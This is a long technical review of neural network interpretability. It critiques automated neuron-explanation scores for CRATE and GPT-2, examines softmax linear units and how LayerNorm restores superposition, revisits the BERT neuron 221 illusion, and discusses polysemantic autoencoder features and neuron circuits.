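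Even a score this high does not guarantee that the description helped predict the neuron's activity. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined OpenAI's published test sets, which list each neuron's top excerpts first. A rule that ignores the description and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulator, which had the description, scored 0.160. So a top-and-random score can come largely from telling active excerpts from inactive ones. Bai and Ma do not report such a baseline.

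Bai and Ma multiply their scores by 100, so a score of 6.36 is a correlation of 0.064. Individual neurons can score far above the average. One neuron in the first layer of their three-layer CRATE model scored 44 on an OpenAI metric, with a description about the regulation of mRNA, carbohydrate metabolism and cancer. Both of the top excerpts they print contain "overexpressed" or "overexpression", which the description does not mention. The neuron may well have a single meaning, but it seems narrower than the explainer's description.

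### CRATE and GPT-2 compared

Bai and Ma trained both designs on the Pile in five sizes. The table shows each model's score, averaged over its layers, excluding the last layer for the two largest sizes.

| Layers | Top-and-random: CRATE | GPT-2 | Random-only: CRATE | GPT-2 | Anthropic: CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
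| 3 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

The 103 percent gain compares CRATE's score of 6.36 with GPT-2's 3.14 on the random-only metric at six layers. Both scores are very low: even CRATE's is a correlation of only 0.064, which accounts for about 0.4 percent of the variation in a neuron's activations. Percentage gains are also a poor guide when the baseline is close to zero. At three layers, mainly because GPT-2 scores only 1.37, CRATE scores six times as high, compared with about twice as high at six layers.

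With one layer, CRATE scores below GPT-2 on all three metrics. This counts against the idea that a sparse-coding step is enough to produce clear neurons, since the one-layer model has such a step and little else. With two or more layers, CRATE scores higher on every metric, and in the two largest sizes its scores also vary less from layer to layer. But at twelve layers its lead is only 0.46 points on the top-and-random metric and 0.23 on Anthropic's.

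Leads this small could come from the scoring procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored autoencoder features in a small language model and found that 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores came from the random draw of excerpts and less than 7 percent from architecture. Averages over many features were steadier than individual scores, but Bai and Ma do not report how much their averages change with new excerpts.

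The results also depend on the simulator. When Bai and Ma replaced the 7-billion-parameter simulator with a 70-billion-parameter one, CRATE's lead over GPT-2 on the top-and-random score fell from 3.4 points to 0.15 at two layers. CRATE kept its lead at six layers, 8.3 to 5.6, and GPT-2's advantage at one layer grew. Bai and Ma conclude that the choice of simulator does not affect the comparison, which fits the six-layer result but not the two-layer one.

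### Other explanations for the gap

CRATE's measured activations are denser than GPT-2's, even though CRATE has sparsity built into its design. Bai and Ma's explanation is that CRATE's neurons encode everything the layer passes on, while GPT-2's encode only what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

This difference could inflate CRATE's lead on the random-only metric. Five excerpts of 64 tokens contain only 320 tokens, and some neurons in the 12-layer GPT-2 were at zero on all of them, which leaves the correlation undefined. If a neuron is active on only one or two tokens, its score depends heavily on the predictions for those tokens. Bai and Ma instead interpret the random-only lead as a sign that CRATE's neurons stay inactive on irrelevant text. Yet they attribute autoencoder features' poor scores on the OpenAI metrics to extreme sparsity, and the same argument may apply to GPT-2's neurons.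 In CRATE's favour, it also leads at every size above one layer on Anthropic's metric, which uses short excerpts that suit sparse activations.

CRATE is also worse at predicting text. In the three-layer models its loss is 3.46, against 3.11 for GPT-2, so the probability it gives the correct next token is about 30 percent lower on geometric average. A weaker model might have simpler neurons that are easier to describe. To check this, Bai and Ma scored the 12-layer CRATE halfway through training and at the end. The loss fell from 2.38 to 2.29 while the average top-and-random score rose slightly, from 6.6 to 6.8, so within this one model better prediction did not make the neurons harder to describe. However, that 0.09 drop in loss is much smaller than the 0.35 gap between CRATE and GPT-2 at three layers.

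Part of the loss gap may come from size. CRATE shares one matrix within each attention head and uses a single matrix where GPT-2's MLP uses two, so the 12-layer CRATE has 81.2 million parameters, compared with 123.6 million for the 12-layer GPT-2. Bai and Ma therefore compare the 12-layer CRATE with the six-layer GPT-2, which has 81.1 million. CRATE still scores higher on all three metrics, though the two models differ in depth. None of these comparisons changes the ISTA step alone, so they can't show whether the higher scores come from sparse coding, the shared matrices or the way the layer rebuilds the stream.

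### Adding a sparse autoencoder

If each CRATE neuron had one meaning, a sparse autoencoder should have little left to separate. Bai and Ma trained autoencoders on the neurons of one-, two- and three-layer CRATE and GPT-2 models, with up to 16 candidate features per neuron. They report that the autoencoders raised scores on Anthropic's metric by 34.8 points for CRATE and 38.1 for GPT-2, while scores on the top-and-random metric fell by 10.2 points for CRATE and rose by 6.5 for GPT-2.

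These figures are totals over the six layers that the three models of each design have between them. CRATE's gain on Anthropic's metric is therefore about 5.8 points per layer. The averages per layer are more informative than the totals:

| Metric | Model | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CRATE | 11.1 | 16.9 |
| Anthropic | GPT-2 | 10.4 | 16.7 |
| Top-and-random | CRATE | 7.9 | 6.2 |
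| Top-and-random | GPT-2 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

(The last row uses the published layer scores, which add up to a gain of 8.2 instead of 6.5.)

Bai and Ma conclude that CRATE's representations are closer to optimal for interpretability, because an autoencoder improves them less. But the autoencoder does raise CRATE's score on Anthropic's metric by half, which suggests that its neurons still mix many meanings.

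The averages give little support to the first reading. On each metric the two designs reach almost the same final score, so CRATE gains less mainly because it starts higher. Its smaller gain therefore adds hardly any evidence about the neurons beyond the earlier comparison between them.

But a higher score after adding an autoencoder does not prove that the neurons mixed meanings. With 16 times as many units, an autoencoder can split one broad meaning, such as "numbers", into narrower ones, such as years and prices, which may be easier to predict. Autoencoder features are also very sparse, which raises their scores on Anthropic's metric regardless of what the neurons were like. Some of the gain may also reflect patterns in the text that are present before any learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025)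 found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights often score about as well as those trained on networks with learned weights. However, that study used a different metric, and the similarity was weaker in small models like those discussed here.

The data show that an autoencoder can still improve on built-in sparse coding, but they can't show how many meanings a typical CRATE neuron has. To find out, researchers would have to identify the autoencoder features that draw on each individual neuron and check whether those features are related. They would also have to change the neuron's activation and see whether its description predicts the effect, because, as OpenAI notes, the scoring method only covers when a neuron is active, not how it affects the rest of the network.

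Bai and Ma tried the second kind of test on a few neurons. When they raised the activations by hand, the tokens that became more likely matched the neurons' descriptions. They point out that this requires no autoencoder and so involves no reconstruction error, but the same is true of steering GPT-2 through its own neurons. A few successes are also weak evidence about the other neurons. When *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they played the causal role described.

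## Softmax linear units: superposition carried through layer normalization

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried to make a transformer's neurons easier to interpret by changing only the activation function in its MLP layers. The new function favours activity concentrated on a few neurons. People who briefly inspected the neurons could make sense of many more of them than in an ordinary transformer. But the network matched an ordinary one's performance only after the team added a normalization step, which brings back activity that the new function suppresses.

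### A function that favours concentrated activity

The team's ordinary models used an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input, so each neuron works independently of the others. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j).

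Here x is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The softmax values add up to one, so neurons with large inputs get most of the total. For example, the input (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). The input (4, 0, 0, 0), with all its activity on one neuron, shrinks only slightly, to about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size.

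The choice of SoLU follows from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a feature can lie along a direction involving many neurons instead of along a single neuron's axis. SoLU shrinks activity that is spread across many neurons, so training with it should favor giving features their own neurons.

### The performance cost and the added LayerNorm

With SoLU alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because discouraging overlap removes the extra capacity that overlap provides.

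Elhage and colleagues then put an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU, hoping it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. This removed nearly all of the performance loss from SoLU. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Results on tests of knowledge and reasoning were also similar overall, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

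Networks that perform equally well can still differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an experiment that joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a learned linear map. The loss rose more when early SoLU layers fed into later GeLU layers than in the reverse case, a difference that ordinary tests do not easily reveal.

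### Why LayerNorm undoes the suppression

Elhage and colleagues came to believe that the extra LayerNorm helped at least partly because it made superposition possible again. The table shows how, using four neurons. It traces one spread-out input and one concentrated input through both steps, leaving out LayerNorm's learned scale and shift.

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
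|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.63 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |

The concentrated vector starts twice as long as the spread-out one. SoLU increases that ratio to six, as intended, but LayerNorm then makes the two vectors equal in length and returns the spread-out one to its original values.

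The same cancellation happens with any input. Write S for the sum of exp(x_j) over all the neurons. Softmax divides every entry by this one number, so

SoLU(x) = (1/S) · x exp(x).

Let m be the average of the entries of x exp(x), and s their standard deviation. Dividing the entries by S divides both m and s by S as well, so S drops out of LayerNorm's formula:

LN(SoLU(x)) = ((x exp(x) − m)/S) / (s/S) = (x exp(x) − m)/s = LN(x exp(x)).

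A network that used x exp(x) instead of SoLU would therefore compute exactly the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train this version and switch to SoLU afterwards. The softmax denominator, which makes the neurons compete, changes the activations that researchers look at but doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

The derivation ignores a small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as an example. This constant can matter in a wide layer. If 3,072 neurons receive independent Gaussian inputs with a variance of one, SoLU's outputs have a variance of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and LayerNorm with that constant restores them to roughly three-quarters of their usual size. Larger weights in the next matrix can compensate for the difference.

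LayerNorm restores a vector's length but not always its pattern. For example, it turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into zeros because it subtracts the average. It also cancels the softmax's denominator but not its exponential, which still favours the largest entry. After the softmax linear unit and LayerNorm, the input (2, 1, −1, −2) becomes about (1.70, −0.24, −0.74, −0.72), which is close to the result for (4, 0, 0, 0). This may be why some features still align with single neurons even though others can pass through in superposition.

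Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before LayerNorm, where the suppression is still visible. In the table, the first neuron's activation is 8.6 times as high for the concentrated input as for the spread-out one before LayerNorm, but only 1.7 times as high after it. Sorting texts by the neuron's SoLU activation would therefore put the spread-out input far down the list, even though the rest of the network receives more than half as much from the neuron for that input as for the concentrated one. LayerNorm can similarly amplify what is left of a pruned network.

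### The blinded neuron study

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand, three members of the team judged 660 neurons. They compared SoLU and ordinary models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, using 60 random neurons from each model. The other 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. The judges saw the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from.

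For each neuron, a judge saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the active tokens highlighted. The judge had one to two minutes to look for a rule, such as "the word apple" or "any phrase relating to music". The judge marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations.

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent without SoLU to about 60 percent with it. With 240 neurons in each group, this difference is very unlikely to be chance. In the 64-layer model the share was 33 percent without SoLU and 42 percent with it, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that SoLU may work less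 well in very deep networks. They did not test either explanation.

The model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary 16-layer model and the SoLU model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from LayerNorm, which is also the step that lets superposition through.

All three judges rated about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons interpretable. Two of them rated about 40 percent of the ordinary neurons interpretable, but the third rated only about 20 percent, and so found a much larger effect. After unblinding the data, the team thought this judge had been less willing to overlook small activations. That would fit the algebra, since SoLU makes many stray activations look smaller.

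The study judged neurons mainly by their strong activations. Judges saw few weak activations, and they saw passages that fit their rule but left the neuron inactive only when these happened to appear in the same excerpt. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that they have become "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed, like the SoLU models, to have clean strong activations.

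### Features hidden in weak activations

The original paper already contained evidence of this problem. Elhage and colleagues collected passages from across a neuron's full range of activations and compared them before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning, many more passages did not fit that meaning after LayerNorm than before it, mostly among the weak activations.

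One researcher checked this more carefully on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fit that description. Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common after LayerNorm than before. The check covered one neuron and was not blinded, but the team considered the effect too striking to be an artefact.

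"Softmax Linear Units" proposes that a SoLU layer has two tiers of features. Some have their own neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. The others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active, because LayerNorm then enlarges what SoLU had shrunk. Someone who looks only at the SoLU activations could miss the second tier and believe they had found all the layer's features.

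The recovery in performance also supports this account, but only indirectly. Adding LayerNorm made superposition possible again and removed the performance loss, which the team describes as circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis. But the extra LayerNorm could also have helped by making training easier, which is why the team originally added it.

*Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an outside test, done at a hackathon, that left the question open. The team searched a one-layer SoLU model for neurons with low activation before LayerNorm and a large effect on the loss after it, and found no such group. But if a feature is spread over many neurons, each may carry only a small share of it, so a search for individually important neurons could miss it. The team also looked at token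 positions where the MLP mattered but no neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm did not enlarge the activations there more than elsewhere. However, they compared average values, which LayerNorm sets to zero before its learned shift. They had not checked their results carefully.

### A net gain for finding features

Elhage and colleagues call SoLU a "double-edged sword" but consider it an improvement. Despite considerable effort, they had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary models, but with SoLU they could easily understand many early neurons. One responded to the word "die" in German, another to "die" in Dutch, and a third to "die" in Afrikaans. In the middle layers they found a neuron for numbers used to count people.

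In a one-layer model, the researchers could also compare a neuron's apparent meaning with its effect. One neuron was active on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of random-looking strings and lowered that of common English words, as one would expect of a base64 neuron.

Whether SoLU is a net gain depends on the purpose. Having more readable neurons helps someone looking for examples of what a network has learned, even if other features remain hidden. But SoLU may do harm when someone is checking that a network contains nothing unexpected, because the hidden features are arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model.

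### Sparse activations with several meanings

By 2023 researchers at Anthropic had given up on removing superposition by changing the architecture. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues report that they tried several ways to make activations sparse during training, and in the extreme case allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can be spread over several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated features.

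They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features.

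Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot produce a language model whose neurons each have a single meaning, and turned to sparse autoencoders. But their example also depends on having too few neurons. With three neurons, the network could use one each for A, B and C and leave all three off for D, which would bring the loss to zero.

Later designs combine strict sparsity with many more neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A later normalization cannot enlarge a zero, so superposed features cannot pass through it as small activations, as they could with SoLU.

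As with CRATE's neurons, a language model wrote a description of each neuron, but here it then only had to judge whether new passages activated the neuron. It was right 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 percent for an ordinary model with the same loss; guessing would give 50 percent. An ordinary model with equally wide layers scored 66.7 percent, so width alone does not explain the gain. The test again favours strong activations, because Korznikov and colleagues sampled active passages in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron. The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the ordinary one to reach the same loss.

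An ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons was trained to imitate one of the wider, sparse layers, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. Removing the extra width therefore brought back the mixing of meanings.

Strict sparsity has hurt performance more on broader text. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only the 64 largest entries of the hidden vector in all but the last two layers. In their largest model, with 24 layers, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64 to 33 percent, although they describe the changes in test accuracy as a few points.

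*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) presents a layer designed to have explicit rules rather than sparse activations. Each unit computes either "A and B" or "A and not B", so anyone can read the rule, but A and B themselves are still mostly polysemantic.

### Ordinary neurons reconsidered

SoLU never became common. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a limitation of a method that draws each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it, because the method works only on SoLU models. Barez and colleagues think SoLU's history suggests that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition, and they see this as a reason to try constraints on the whole network, such as sparse weights.

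Some recent work also suggests that ordinary neurons are more useful than the SoLU team had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control how a language model matches verbs to their subjects. They used existing models with no special activation function.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared ordinary neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse models trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input through more interpretable units. The neurons were about as easy to tell apart by meaning as the transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when the test covered the whole range of activation. Judges in the SoLU study saw only strong activations, so a study like it would have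 missed this difference.

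## BERT neurons and autoencoder features whose meaning changes with the text

The judges in the SoLU study looked for something common to the passages that activated a neuron most strongly. This is the usual way to name a unit, and automatic scoring starts the same way.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that this method encourages researchers to assume that the top inputs are typical of what the unit responds to, that the unit handles a well-defined part of the network's task, and that the unit is typical of the network. Two results give reason to doubt the first assumption. In the SoLU models, unrelated passages also produced weak activations. In an experiment on BERT, a unit's top inputs changed completely when the researchers switched datasets.

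### Neuron 221

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, adds a special marker to the start of every input. Many users treat the final layer's vector for that marker as a summary of the sentence. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected these vectors for 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They call each of a vector's 768 values a neuron, although these values are part of a layer's output, not hidden neurons of an MLP.

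For each neuron they ranked the sentences in every dataset separately. The table shows what came out on top for neuron 221.

| Dataset | Sentences | Content | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 164,246 | Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| QNLI | 58,645 | Passages from Wikipedia | Events introduced by a date |
| Books | 198,085 | Sentences from online novels | Characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |
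| Wiki | 203,736 | A random part of Wikipedia | Not shown |

Someone who had only the Quora questions would probably have called this a song-title neuron. A reader could confidently describe the neuron from any one list, but that description wouldn't fit the other lists. Many other neurons behaved the same way.

### Patterns in random directions

To measure how common the effect was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators lists of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences shared a property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Some lists held the sentences that activated a neuron most. Others held the sentences whose vectors had the largest dot products with a random direction, which was a vector of random numbers. The rest held sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each list, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or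 chosen at random.

| Ten sentences from | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron's ranking | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 |
| The top of a random direction's ranking | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 |
| A random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 |

The annotators found few patterns in random sentences, so they weren't just imagining them. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, and there is no reason to think BERT uses a randomly chosen direction. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron has a meaning. Shi and colleagues note that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points either way, but both are clearly higher than the rate for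 random sentences.

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. The published counts for the separate datasets add up to only 25, so this average may be based on fewer than 25 neurons. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the same thing happens earlier in the network.

### How a direction without a meaning produces a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets and partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, so a simple linear classifier can usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near one another, and so to be similar.

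An invented two-dimensional example shows how this works. Each dataset has three clusters of sentences at arbitrary positions. The last two columns give each cluster's activation along the first coordinate, which represents a neuron, and along another direction, (0.6, 0.8).

| Dataset | Cluster | Position | First coordinate | Other direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | (3, 4) | 3 | 5.0 |
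| Questions | Mathematics | (1, 6) | 1 | 5.4 |
| Questions | Travel | (0, 4) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | (2, −5) | 2 | −2.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Minerals | (1, −3) | 1 | −1.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Football | (0, −6) | 0 | −4.8 |

The first coordinate looks like a song detector on the questions and a detector of dated events on the encyclopedia. The other direction looks like a detector of mathematics on the questions and of minerals on the encyclopedia. All four descriptions fit the top sentences perfectly, but they reflect only which cluster happens to lie furthest along each direction.

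To test this account on BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether top sentences were as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are close to zero. These results support a link between patterns and closeness, but not their stronger conclusion that the patterns come mainly from closeness.

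Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. The 1 percent of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists. The song questions for neuron 221 contain the same doubled quotation marks as that question, so odd punctuation may explain the neuron's list better than songs do. But outliers do not fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the team removed the most distant 10 percent of questions. The annotators also differed, with one finding about one pattern for every two lists and another finding three.

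*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a 2023 paper on a different illusion, attributes the BERT result to polysemanticity, meaning that neuron 221 really responds to several features. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the geometric one, because if BERT stores its features in superposition, a random direction will also overlap with several of them and respond to a mixture.

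### Autoencoder features with several meanings

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate such mixtures into features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts, while the features seemed much clearer. A comparison of 100 of each gave the same result.

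But autoencoder training rewards accurate reconstruction and low total activation, and doesn't directly reward features for having a single meaning. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that autoencoders that do best on these two goals routinely mix concepts. In the paper's toy model, the best degree of mixing depends on how often concepts occur together.

Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one and always appear together in the training text, each with strength 1. Two separate features would need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct the pair. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it just as well with an activation of only 1.41, so training favours it. On the training text, this feature represents the combination. On text where only one of the concepts appears, it responds at half strength, provided that its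 encoder uses the same direction as its decoder. The feature's apparent meaning changes with the text, as it did for the BERT neurons.

The October 2026 study *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* sampled over 28,000 features from more than 600 autoencoders, most of them trained on models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and looked for mixed features. The researchers suspected that ordinary averages hide the problem because they count every feature equally, even though a few features supply much of the activation. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features out of thousands supply 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input. The researchers therefore ranked each autoencoder's features by dominance, the average share of total activation that a feature supplies, and compared the top quarter with the rest.

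For each sampled feature, a language model read the 20 passages with the strongest activations and wrote a short description, averaging about 23 words. A second copy of the model used the description to try to rank three new passages by activation, one each with high, medium and low activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The model got it right 61.8 percent of the time for dominant features and 64.1 percent for the rest.

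The gap is small and uneven. It appeared in 65 percent of the autoencoders and was largest, at five to six points, in two designs that keep a fixed number of the strongest activations. Two other designs showed no significant gap. In larger Qwen3 models, only 42 to 50 percent of autoencoders had lower scores for dominant features, no more than would be expected if dominance made no difference.

Weak models could cause low scores here, as they could for CRATE's neurons, but they seem unlikely to explain the gap. On six autoencoders, replacing the small model Mistral-7B with the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles widened the gap from 11 to 19 points.

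Artificial data gave more direct evidence of mixing. The researchers trained autoencoders on data they generated from 128 known concepts, so they could compare features with the concepts themselves instead of with written descriptions. The table shows how closely features tracked their best-matching concept and their best-matching "either A or B" combination of concepts, on data not used to choose the match.

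| Features | Correlation with one concept | Correlation with "either A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant quarter | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| All others | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Both the dominant features and the others matched a combination of two concepts better than any single concept, as expected of features with several meanings. The dominant features were closer to a single concept than the others on this measure, which complicates the study's main claim. They did slightly worse on a different measure, how reliably a concept is present when its feature is active. They scored about 0.09 and the others about 0.11, where 1 would mean that a feature is never active without its concept. The difference between the groups is tiny compared with how far both are from 1.

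The study also found the opposite problem, one meaning divided among several features. Two features counted as redundant if their decoder directions, which determine what they contribute to the reconstruction, were nearly parallel (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In the median autoencoder, dominant features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Some partners were active in different places. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for colour in one grammatical setting and another for colour elsewhere, and a person reading either feature's top passages could mistake the setting for part of its meaning.

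The study took the passages for its descriptions and its tests from the same body of text, so it did not repeat the BERT experiment on autoencoder features. It shows that many features lack a single clear meaning even within that text, but not how often a description that works on one dataset fails on another.

### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

One can instead keep the original neurons and measure how many a task requires. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on this preference from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set the others to their average values. They then tested the altered model on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence types.

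About 200 of almost 460,000 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons. Circuits of autoencoder features were about as large. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they used the entries of the MLP's output instead of its hidden neurons. Circuits built from output entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from hidden neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, this is probably because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. The MLP's second matrix then mixes the neurons, and features have no similar reason to line up with the entries of its output. The BERT "neurons" are also entries of a layer's output,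 which may be why they looked no more meaningful than random directions. The same comparison on hidden MLP neurons could turn out differently.

The method of estimating effects also mattered. With an older method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits. The new method holds the nonlinear parts of the model, including the divisor in the normalization step, fixed at their values for the current input. This is an approximation, but Arora and colleagues used it only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits in the unmodified model.

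Describing a network by its neurons also leaves no reconstruction error, and learned features may overlap with neurons more than the different names suggest. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that each track a single MLP neuron in when they activate, what they read and what they write.

However, a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons have clear meanings. Each of the 200 neurons might respond to five unrelated things, one of which is grammatical number. Of those five, sentences about secretaries and cars would contain only grammatical number, so the circuit would be just as small as if the neurons responded to nothing else.

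The published descriptions suggest that something like this happens. A neuron in Llama can have a positive or a negative activation, so an automatic method describes each side separately. For one neuron in the agreement circuit, the positive description concerns chemical production processes, and the negative one lists French words such as "pourrait" and "va". The French words fit the task because they are third-person singular verb forms, but the chemistry doesn't fit. Arora and colleagues also manually excluded 12 neurons from their later circuits because those neurons were active on every task and at many positions.

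One of those later circuits, for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", has 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's answer as expected. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. This is good evidence about the 23 neurons, but it doesn't explain the other 234. The researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

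### Which checks expose the illusion

Other datasets expose the problem with neuron 221, but only if researchers look at each one separately. More sentences from the same dataset would not have exposed it, because they would probably have produced more song questions. In the two-dimensional example, sorting all the sentences together by the first coordinate would put songs at the top and leave out the dated events. Similarly, in 62 percent of comparisons between two datasets, all ten of a BERT neuron's top activations in one dataset were higher than all ten in the other, so a combined top-ten list would have left out the second dataset.

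This weakens a defence in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote a particular next token. The paper argues that its descriptions are less prone to the illusion because they come from the Pile, a varied collection of text, and because each set of top passages draws on at least two parts of that collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations came only from certain contexts.

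Weak activations reveal other meanings within a dataset if the test accounts for activation strength. The ranking test in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* showed gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points on two autoencoders, but a test that measured only whether a feature was active showed almost no gap on either.

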